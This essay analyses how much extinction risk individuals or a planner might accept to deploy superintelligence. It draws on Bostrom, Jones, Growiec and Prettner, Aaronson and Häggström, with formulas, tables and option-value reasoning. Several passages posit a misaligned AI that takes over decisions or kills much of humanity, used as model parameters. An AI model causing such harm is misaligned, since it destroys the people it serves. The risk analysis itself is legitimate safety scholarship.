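# Personal risk tolerance and collective decisions about AI and other possibly catastrophic technologies

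## What the button question asks

Some technologies could bring great benefits but could also kill everyone if something went wrong. People have already faced at least one decision of this kind. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and concluded that ignition was very unlikely. Their report, dated 1946, still ended with a call for further work, as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know this when the test went ahead.

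Today the main case is artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates hope it would cure diseases and slow or reverse ageing, while critics fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

The button case is a thought experiment that simplifies the decision. You can press a button that deploys a new technology. With probability p the technology kills everyone, and otherwise it brings large benefits. If you don't press the button, life goes on without the technology. Your acceptable risk is the highest p at which you would still favour deployment. Suppose yours is well above zero. Does your willingness to take that risk give you, or anyone else, a principled reason to accept it on behalf of everyone?

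The standard example below uses fixed numbers, mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

| Outcome | Years left per person | Years left for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 40 | 320 billion |
| Deployment succeeds | 1,400 | 11.2 trillion |
| Deployment fails | 0 | 0 |

Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He gets 1,400 years by supposing that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

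The example assumes everyone has 40 years left to live, though a child has more and a dying patient has almost none. It counts only people alive now. It also treats death as the worst outcome, but one reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that an AI controlled by a powerful few might leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which could be worse.

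The single button is also a simplification, because developers release one model after another. Häggström warns against applying the same acceptable risk separately to each release. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the total chance would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

The usual tool for choices of this kind is expected utility. For each option, the chooser gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The chooser should then take the option with the highest total.

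Suppose a woman has 40 years left and someone offers her a coin flip. Heads doubles her remaining life to 80 years, and tails kills her at once. If she values every year equally, both options come to 40 expected years and she has no reason to prefer either. But Bostrom remarks that few people would accept such a flip, and that people might refuse even if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life.

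Refusing here is risk aversion, a preference for the safer option over a gamble with the same average payoff. A common way to represent it is to let later years add less value than earlier ones. If the woman values a life by the square root of its remaining length, 40 certain years are worth 6.3 to her and the coin flip is worth half the square root of 80, about 4.5. Twenty certain years would also be worth about 4.5, so she would refuse the flip even if the alternative were only 25 years.

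Neither her refusal nor the indifference of someone who values every year equally is irrational. Expected utility takes the chooser's values as an input, so she can use it to find the option that fits her values. But it can't alone determine how her values should weigh against those of the people who would die with her.

### The taxi and the operation

The two sides of the debate use different analogies. In Häggström's, you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. You decline, of course. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death reduces expected life by about 146 days, far more than the five minutes saved. If time were all that mattered, the jump would be worth it only at a crash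 risk below about one in four million.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He grants that the cases differ. The taxi passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The good that the model might do and the number of lives at risk are both vastly larger with AI. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people concerned. Häggström thinks these differences strengthen the case for restraint.

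That is less clear than he suggests when it comes to the size of the stakes, because the benefit has grown along with the danger. Each taxi passenger risks 40 years of life to gain five minutes, while each person in the standard example risks 40 years to gain 1,360 years.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks the common comparison with Russian roulette is a mistake, because "the baseline is not safe". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. On his simplest calculation, which counts only expected years of life,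 launching at once is better than never launching as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

Most of the disagreement is about what happens if nobody acts. The taxi passengers who wait will cross the bridge a few minutes later, in perfect health, but the heart patient who waits will die. Anyone who uses the taxi analogy therefore assumes that waiting is safe and sacrifices little, while anyone who uses the operation analogy assumes that waiting is fatal and that the operation, if it works, is the only cure available.

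Which assumption is closer to the truth seems to depend on the decision. Delaying a single model for a few months deprives its users of a useful product for that time, which looks like the taxi case. Giving up superintelligence for good might mean giving up a cure for ageing, if superintelligence would deliver one, which looks more like the operation.

The medical analogy also fits imperfectly because a patient who dies in surgery is survived by other people, including children, doctors and other patients. Without the technology, the 8 billion people in the standard example also die, but at different times, and others come after them. If the button fails, no one comes after them. Each living person may be in the heart patient's position without humanity as a whole being terminally ill.

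Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a different complaint in the same discussion. He argued that in Bostrom's version, a social planner in effect decides when to operate, without considering the patient's own preferences. People care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral standpoint, and that it was not the one he would endorse all things considered. The paper does not recommend any policy.

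### What "I would press it" can mean

Someone who says "I would press it" may mean that they prefer a world that deploys the technology, even with the danger, to a world that never does. They could still think that deploying it in ten years would be much better than deploying it today.

It can also be a statement about the speaker's own life, like a mountaineer's acceptance of the risks of a climb. A man of 85 with a failing heart might gladly risk his last two years for a chance to live for centuries. His granddaughter might find the same odds appalling, and neither would necessarily be mistaken.

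The speaker may instead be making a moral judgement that deployment would be right once everyone's interests are given due weight. That judgement can differ from the speaker's willingness to take the risk personally. A person might take the bet for herself but think it monstrous to take it for strangers. A contented 25-year-old might prefer not to face the risk himself but still think deployment right, because he believes the sick and the old have the stronger claim.

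People who answer the button question seldom separate these meanings. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order that "we should all learn" the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02. Everyone would share both the answers and the risk, though his remark reads as one about his own curiosity. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction comes to 160 million expected deaths.

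Some readers took the 2% for a forecast. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson distinguished the risk he would accept from the risk he expected. Asked for a forecast, he also gave about 2%, as the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing the research "with extreme caution". He was now weighing what might happen to everyone, which calls for a different kind of defence than a personal taste for knowledge does.

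Häggström will not name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it lies far below the current danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk would mean an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which he calls an awful lot for a single technical product. But he declines to rule out taking that risk on this ground alone, since theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

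### From "I would press it" to "we should accept the risk"

Three gaps separate a sincere "I would press it" from the conclusion that humanity should accept the danger.

There may be better options than launching now or never. Someone who would accept a 20% risk if the only alternative were never having the technology may well refuse that risk today if a year of safety work would halve it. Bostrom accepts this, and most of his paper concerns when to launch. In his analogy, too, a patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, and other treatments might become available. A reader of the paper complained that it gave too little weight to ordinary medical research as a way of extending lives, and Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

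A mountaineer's willingness to risk death helps settle whether her climb is acceptable because the life at stake is her own. Whoever presses the button also risks 8 billion other lives, and the presser's private interest may be a poor guide to what is good for everyone else. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should be willing to run higher risks than that. One of Häggström's complaints in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, is that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström also guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

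Finally, a person can be right about what should happen without being entitled to make it happen. A surgeon who knows that an operation is a patient's best chance is still not allowed to operate if the patient has refused. Similarly, a developer who has the probabilities right, cares about everyone equally and reaches the correct answer might still not be entitled to make the decision.

Companies are making decisions of this kind in late 2026. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to allow more time for security and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Anthropic was free to make this decision itself. On the same day Altman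 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits are so far only a proposal. Less than a week earlier, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, had described alarm inside both companies about their unreleased models.

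## Working out the risk one person would accept

Someone who cares only about how many years they have left can work out their acceptable risk in one line. In the standard example, pressing the button gives them more expected years when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of success must exceed about 2.9%, which is where Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from. In this now-or-never model, the only options are to launch immediately or never.

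He also gives a general version. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death without the technology and m1 the yearly risk after a success. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Since life expectancy is again one divided by the yearly risk, the quality-adjusted length of a life is q0/m0 without the technology and q1/m1 with it, and pressing is better when

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

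With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the limit is 97% again. If life after a success were also twice as good, the limit would rise only to 98.6%. Age and health make little difference either. The limit would be 95% for a child with 70 years left and 99.6% for a sick person with five years left.

The limit is so high because success would add so many years of life. Suppose the technology did not affect ageing and success added only 20 years, for a total of 60. The acceptable risk would then be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and age would matter a great deal. The child with 70 years left would accept a risk of up to 22%, and the sick person with five years left would accept up to 80%.

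Nobody knows how many years of life a successful superintelligence would bring, but even a small chance of a very long life greatly raises the expected number. If success had a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brought 60, it would be worth 194 expected years, and the acceptable risk would be 79%. A person who finds that figure absurd may value the 1,000th year of their life less than the next one.

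### When extra years count for less

The woman who valued a life by the square root of its length would accept a risk of up to 83% to press the button, even though she refused the coin flip. To her, 1,400 years are worth 37.4 and 40 years are worth 6.3. Although the square root grows slowly, it has no upper limit, so a long enough life can make up for almost any danger.

The answer is very different if the value of a longer life levels off. As an illustration, suppose a person values a remaining life of L years at

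u(L) = 1 − exp(−L/40)

On this scale, immediate death is worth 0, 40 years are worth 0.63, 80 years are worth 0.86, and 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 1. Pressing is better when 1 − p exceeds 0.63, so the highest acceptable risk is about 37%. A million years would also be worth almost exactly 1, so promising a longer life could not raise the limit. The formula is an example with convenient numbers, and nobody has shown that people's values follow it.

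Bostrom takes his own figures from health economics, where researchers have estimated how much people value lives of different lengths. In these estimates, the value of a life is usually proportional to the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. His middle value, 0.74, gives an acceptable risk of 93% when applied directly to 40 and 1,400 years, and even the lowest, 0.65, gives 90%. He also tries a curve that levels off, but about six times more slowly than the one in the illustration.

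The evidence therefore weakly favours the higher limits. Studies of this kind concern lives of ordinary length, but the button question depends on the part of the curve that covers much longer lives, which nobody has measured. Two curves can show nearly the same difference between 20 years and 40 but completely different ones between 400 and 1,400.

Impatience also lowers the acceptable risk. Economists often assume that people care a little less about each later year simply because it is later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, a life with 40 expected years is worth about 18 undiscounted years and a life with 1,400 expected years is worth about 33. The acceptable risk falls from 97% without discounting to 44%. If the longer life were also twice as good, the acceptable risk would be 72%.

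| How the person values remaining years | Acceptable risk, 40 years against 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Every year equally | 97% |
| Power of 0.74 (Bostrom's middle estimate) | 93% |
| Square root | 83% |
| Every year equally, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Levelling off, as in the illustration | 37% |

A more radical view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that a life can be complete. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond 70 makes a person little better off. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 anyway would gain almost nothing from 1,400 years of life, and would accept a risk only in return for better years. If life became twice as good, they would accept a risk of up to 50%.

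Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that people find very long lives unattractive because they associate old age with illness, loneliness and dependence, which the technology is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people in their eighties still want to live, but much weaker evidence about the value of an eighth century of life, because the patients were trading months.

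### Trading survival for wealth

So far the benefit has been time, but economists have more often asked how much danger people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built a simple model in which society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption stays at the higher level permanently.

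Running the AI for one more year has a benefit of g, measured as a share of consumption. Its cost is the probability δ multiplied by the value of the life that might be lost. Jones writes the value of a year of life as v(c), expressed in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is yearly consumption, u(c) is how good a year is at that level, and u′(c) is the improvement from a little more consumption. It makes sense to continue as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, and to stop when

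v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population cancels out, so the same condition describes a single person who faces the same growth and the same danger.

Jones estimates v(c) from the value economists place on preventing a death in the United States. This is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each remaining year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

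He supposes that AI could raise growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, then g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v(c), is only six, so the AI should run. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more in comparison. The AI should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable. Jones measures this with γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v(c) goes from 6 to 10. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and 40 years at a yearly risk of 1% give a 33% chance of extinction. A person with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for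 a 55-fold rise in living standards.

When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much value as the one before. In Jones's calibration, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6, a year at twice that level is worth 6.5, and the value never exceeds 7, however high consumption rises. The AI should now run for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

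If the yearly risk is 2%, however, g/δ is 5, which is below the present value of a year of life, so nobody with any of these three attitudes should run the AI at all. For someone with logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% takes the acceptable total risk from 33% to zero. It reaches zero at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says his figures of 1% and 2% are made up for illustration, so his model can show which assumptions matter, but it can't provide a limit for anyone to act on.

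In this model, people in different circumstances might also reasonably disagree. By Jones's formula, a year of life is worth about 2.5 years of consumption to someone with a γ of 2 who consumes half the American average. That person would want the AI to run even at a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American should refuse. A poor person has more to gain from growth and gives up less consumption by dying. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

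### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and people live for either 100 or 200 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

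| γ | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite wealth, 100-year lives | Infinite wealth, 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. A year of life today already has six-sevenths of the value it could ever have. Infinite wealth adds the last seventh, which would justify a risk of 14% if wealth would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually deliver much of that seventh anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

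Doubling the length of life does far more than extra wealth. An extra year of life is worth between 6 and 7, while extra wealth only moves the value of an existing year a little closer to 7. Jones says that mortality and extinction are in the same units. Extinction takes away years of life and a cure gives them back, so the diminishing value of money hardly affects the comparison.

This is why Jones and Bostrom can both be right about the risk worth accepting for the benefits each assumes, even though they seem to disagree. If successful AI in Jones's model extended lives to 1,400 years instead of 200, the acceptable risk would be about 50% with γ at 2 and 10% growth. That is still below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year.

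Jones's result depends on an assumption that he never tests. In his model, a person's 150th year is as valuable as their 50th, apart from discounting. If the value of time levelled off as the value of money does, there would also be a limit on the risk that a longer life could justify. With the levelling value from the earlier illustration, going from 100 years to 200 would justify a risk of only about 8%.

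### A much lower estimate

Growiec and Prettner reach far lower limits by a similar method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). The term p(doom) is popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In their model, a benevolent planner compares two futures. In one, humans stay in control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions, and either growth rises to as much as 40% a year because the AI's goals match human welfare, or everyone dies immediately because they don't.

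The acceptable risk is the probability of immediate death at which the two futures have the same expected welfare. The table below uses growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. The symbol θ stands for the same kind of risk aversion as Jones's γ.

| θ | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

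They regard a θ of 1.5 as realistic, so their main answer is 0.28%, or about one in 360. They also ask how late extinction would have to come for the planner to accept faster growth even if extinction was certain. The answer is 196 years after the AI takes over if θ is 1.5, but only 42 years if θ is 1.

The drop from 45% to 0.28% is suspiciously large for such a small change in θ, and most of it seems to come from how the model values life at the start. Growiec and Prettner set the value of a year to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, the minimum is about 85 cents a year, far less than anyone could survive on.

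With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life today worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Life then already has 99.5% of the value it would have with unlimited wealth. Lowering the value of a year of life to Jones's six years of consumption, with the same θ, growth rates and discount rate, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

Jones's starting point looks more believable, because it reflects what people and governments pay to reduce the risk of death. But those payments concern small risks to individuals, and extending them to a large risk to everyone is also a leap. Each model also uses a single number to describe both how much people dislike swings in their consumption and how much extinction risk they should accept. No one has established that these go together, a weakness Growiec and Prettner acknowledge.

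The 0.28% figure also excludes the benefit of longer lives, which mattered most in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive under any of their assumptions. But they doubt that AI would necessarily lower mortality, since it might also help create deadly pathogens or make nuclear war more likely.

Another of their results shows that someone can accept a high risk when the choice is between having the technology now and never having it, and still be willing to give up a great deal for safety. The planner with θ at 1, who would take a 45% risk if the only alternative were to go without the technology, would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. An executive who names a high acceptable risk has therefore not given a reason to spend less on safety research.

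### Aaronson's two per cent

Aaronson arrived at his Faust parameter of up to 2% without any such model. The benefit he considered was knowledge, not longer life or greater wealth, so his figure is hard to compare with Bostrom's 97%. Someone who would accept a 2% risk for knowledge alone might accept a much higher risk for knowledge and another thousand years of life.

A person with 40 years left who values each year equally and would accept a risk of up to 2% and no higher must value the answers as much as about ten more months of life, because a 98% chance of 40 years and ten months is worth about the same as a certain 40 years. Counting everyone alive would not change this, as long as each person valued the answers equally. A 2% risk doesn't seem reckless for a scientist who has spent his life on such questions, but it might seem so to the many people who would not trade ten months of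 life for a proof of a famous conjecture.

In March 2023 Aaronson also explained why AI did not frighten him more, and called his answer emotional. The advice to destroy a more intelligent stranger before it can do harm reminded him of the school bullies and administrators he had fought as a gifted child. He also doubted that great intelligence combines easily with a pointless goal such as making paperclips, since education has tended to improve people's aims as well as their abilities.

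These are reasons to think a catastrophe less likely, or to feel less afraid of one. They do not explain why the acceptable risk should be 2% rather than 0.2% or 20%. Probably only a report of how much he values the answers could explain that.

### What the formulas leave out

Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis concerns people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. Bostrom does discuss concern for others. He writes that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man may prefer an earlier one for the sake of his parents. Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations.

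For the now-or-never choice, he is right to separate love for living relatives from concern about what happens after everyone now alive has died. Love for living relatives hardly changes the limit. A father who cares as much about his daughter's years as his own has twice as much to lose if the button fails, but also twice as much to gain if it works. Concern about the later future is different, because extinction would destroy that future and ordinary deaths would not.

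Suppose a woman with 40 years left values the continuation of humanity as much as K extra years of her own life. She keeps this value if nobody presses the button and also if the technology works, and she loses it if the technology fails. She should press when

(1 − p) × (1,400 + K) > 40 + K

so her acceptable risk is 1,360/(1,400 + K). With K at zero it is 97%. With K at 1,400, so that humanity's continuation matters as much to her as the whole of her own extended life, it is 49%. To bring it down to 1%, K would have to be about 135,000 years.

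If the value of her own years levels off as in the illustration, much less concern for humanity's continuation is enough to lower her limit substantially. Caring about it as much as about the longest possible life of her own would lower the limit from 37% to 18%, and caring ten times as much would lower it to about 3%. A person may therefore be consistent in refusing to accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, if they find the later centuries of that life less attractive than Bostrom assumes and care a good deal about what happens after their death. The argument here requires only that some people care about future people, and whether everyone ought to is a separate moral question.

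Häggström anticipates that a defender of the 97% figure could call such people confused and say they would accept the gamble if they understood their own interests. He calls this reply a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he objects to a version that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. The mathematics doesn't support the reply either, because a formula that leaves out something a person cares about gives the wrong answer for that person, even if the arithmetic is correct.

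Another objection concerns who dies. In Bostrom's formula, p is the probability that everyone dies, but a footnote adds that it could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population killed. If a technology were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the rest live for 1,400 years, each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. About 7.8 billion people would die so that 240 million could live for centuries, and the formula would count this as an improvement. If extra years have diminishing value, the rule permits fewer killings, but with the levelling value from the illustration it would still permit just under 3 billion.

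Bostrom notes in the same footnote that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. If it killed half of humanity at random and the survivors lived for 1,400 years, each person's life expectancy would still be 700 years. That assumes, very optimistically, that an AI willing to kill billions would give the survivors long and good lives.

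Bostrom usually answers such criticism by saying that he is exploring one moral standpoint and not recommending a policy. Häggström finds this evasive. He thinks an author has to take responsibility for choosing to publish this calculation first and leave future generations for later. Bostrom's answer is a fair defence of the paper's claims. It also implies that something outside the formula has to explain why killing billions of people to lengthen other people's lives would be wrong.

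Giving extra weight to the worst off might supply the explanation, depending on how we decide who is worst off. Bostrom considers weighting people by how badly off they would be without the technology, and concludes that this favours launching earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose. Weighting people by how they end up would instead count against the killings, since the people killed would be the worst off.

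Jones notes a related limit of his model. It treats the death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of human extinction, because each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying in both cases. He writes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that taking this feeling seriously could lower the acceptable risks. Growiec and Prettner suggest why people might feel this way. Having children is a hedge against one's own death, because a family can continue after losing a member, but not against a disaster that kills everyone at once.

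## Deciding whether to wait when the step cannot be undone

The calculations of acceptable risk so far mostly compare having the technology now with never having it. A third option is to launch later, when the technology may be safer, and including this option can completely change how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a woman in the standard example would accept a 5% risk of extinction rather than never have the technology. Pressing the button gives her 1,330 expected years of life, against 40 if nobody ever presses it. Suppose also that one more year of work would cut the risk to 1%. If she waits, she has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but her expected years still rise to about 1,353. She has no reason to take the 5% gamble today, even though she would have taken it as a last resort.

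She would accept a risk of up to 97% if the alternative were never taking the step, but only about 3.4% if she could instead wait a year and take it at a 1% risk. Her values are the same in both cases, so an acceptable risk means little unless the person also says what they would otherwise do.

If cutting the risk to 1% took more than about 20 months, though, she would do better to launch today at 5%, because her chance of dying during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

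### The value of keeping a choice open

In this example everyone knows in advance how much safer the technology will become. Usually nobody does, and one reason to wait is to find out. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which concerns the development of natural areas. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

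Suppose a planner can flood a valley to build a dam, and nobody can restore the valley afterwards. The dam would be worth 10 in this period and 10 in the next. The untouched valley is worth 8 in this period and, with equal probability, either 16 or nothing in the next. By then the planner will know which.

| Plan | This period | Next period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
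| Never build | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 13 | 21 |

On average the dam is worth more than the valley in both periods, so a planner who looked only at averages would build now. But a planner who waits can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 16, or build the dam, worth 10, if the valley turns out to be worth nothing. Those two outcomes average 13, so waiting gains 3 in the second period, more than the 2 it loses in the first. Henry argued that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

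This planner isn't risk-averse, since all the totals are plain averages. Waiting is better because the planner will know more by the next period and couldn't undo the dam once it was built. If the planner learned nothing by the next period, waiting would bring only 18. If the dam could be removed and the valley restored at no cost, the planner should build at once, collect 10, and remove the dam later if the valley proved valuable, for a total of 23.

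With the button, the option value of waiting depends heavily on what people can do if they learn the technology is flawed. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be sound or fatally flawed, and that everyone lives for 1,400 years if it is sound. Launching now gives each person 700 expected years. A year of testing would reveal whether it is flawed, but if people can only respond to a flaw by giving up the technology, waiting gives about 703. Giving up a flawed technology saves each person only 40 years of life, and the delay offsets most of the expected gain.

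The test is worth far more if engineers could repair the flaw with another five years of work, because waiting would then give about 1,290 expected years. It is also worth more to someone for whom the value of a longer life levels off, as in the illustration, where 40 years are worth 0.63 and 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 1. Even if nobody could repair the flaw, the test would raise that person's expected value from 0.50 to about 0.80, because they already value the life they have so highly.

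Most technologies can also spread gradually, from one industry to the next. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity faster than the old one but might cause a disaster, after which some industries that had adopted it might be unable to switch back. In the model, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and more quickly later. Private firms adopt it too fast if they bear only part of the damage.

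Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, because a more powerful technology would then do more harm. But gradual adoption limits the damage only when the damage depends on how widely people use the technology. If one system in one laboratory could kill everyone, restricting its use to a few industries would offer little protection.

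### What cannot be undone

Extinction is irreversible in the strictest sense, since nobody would remain to correct the mistake. Other steps are irreversible only in practice. People might survive a harmful technology but be unable to get rid of it, perhaps because the economy depends on it or because thousands of people have copied the software. A later generation might still manage to remove it, though with great sacrifice.

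Waiting a year keeps the choice open for humanity as a whole, but it can't be undone for the people who die in the meantime. A man with six months to live would lose his only chance of being saved by the technology. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during that year, and their deaths would be as final as any that the technology might cause.

The dam planner loses some electricity by waiting, but delaying this technology loses lives, so the value of keeping options open does not by itself justify delay. It is still a reason to delay if extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, which depends partly on whether people who do not yet exist count. If only people alive today count, the decision depends on how many of them would die during the wait and how many the extra safety would save.

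Refusing the technology would also be irreversible if later generations could not change the decision. Someone who objects to launching because it cannot be undone should also object to a ban that nobody could lift. A pause with a realistic way of ending does not have this problem.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom turns the question about people alive today into a formula. As before, m0 and m1 are a person's yearly risks of death without the technology and after a success. If developers launched today, the technology would kill everyone with probability p0. Safety work reduces this danger by the same fraction every year, so after t years the risk is

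p(t) = p0 × exp(−r × t)

where r measures the speed of progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. A person's expected years, given a launch after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 × t))/m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the length of life that follows. E(t) is highest at

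t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

In the standard example, m0 is 0.025 and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If the risk falls by 10% a year, (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1) is 5.37. The value in the brackets is then 1.07 for a starting risk of 20%, which means waiting about eight months, and 2.68 for a starting risk of 50%, which means waiting about 9.4 years.

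The risk of catastrophe at launch is about 19% in both cases. At that level, another year of work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch with an 81% chance of success, which is also a loss of about two percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19%, because the safety gain is then larger than the loss. The starting risk doesn't change this threshold, only how long it takes to reach it. If the risk starts below 19%, say at 5%, the best time to launch is immediately.

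The table shows the best waiting time for several speeds of progress. The same formula gives the risk at launch whenever some waiting is worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
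| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress in safety work favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, and only when the starting risk is high. Häggström remarks that Bostrom's model sometimes favours launching at once even at a 95% risk. This happens when safety work achieves nothing, so the choice is between launching now and never launching.

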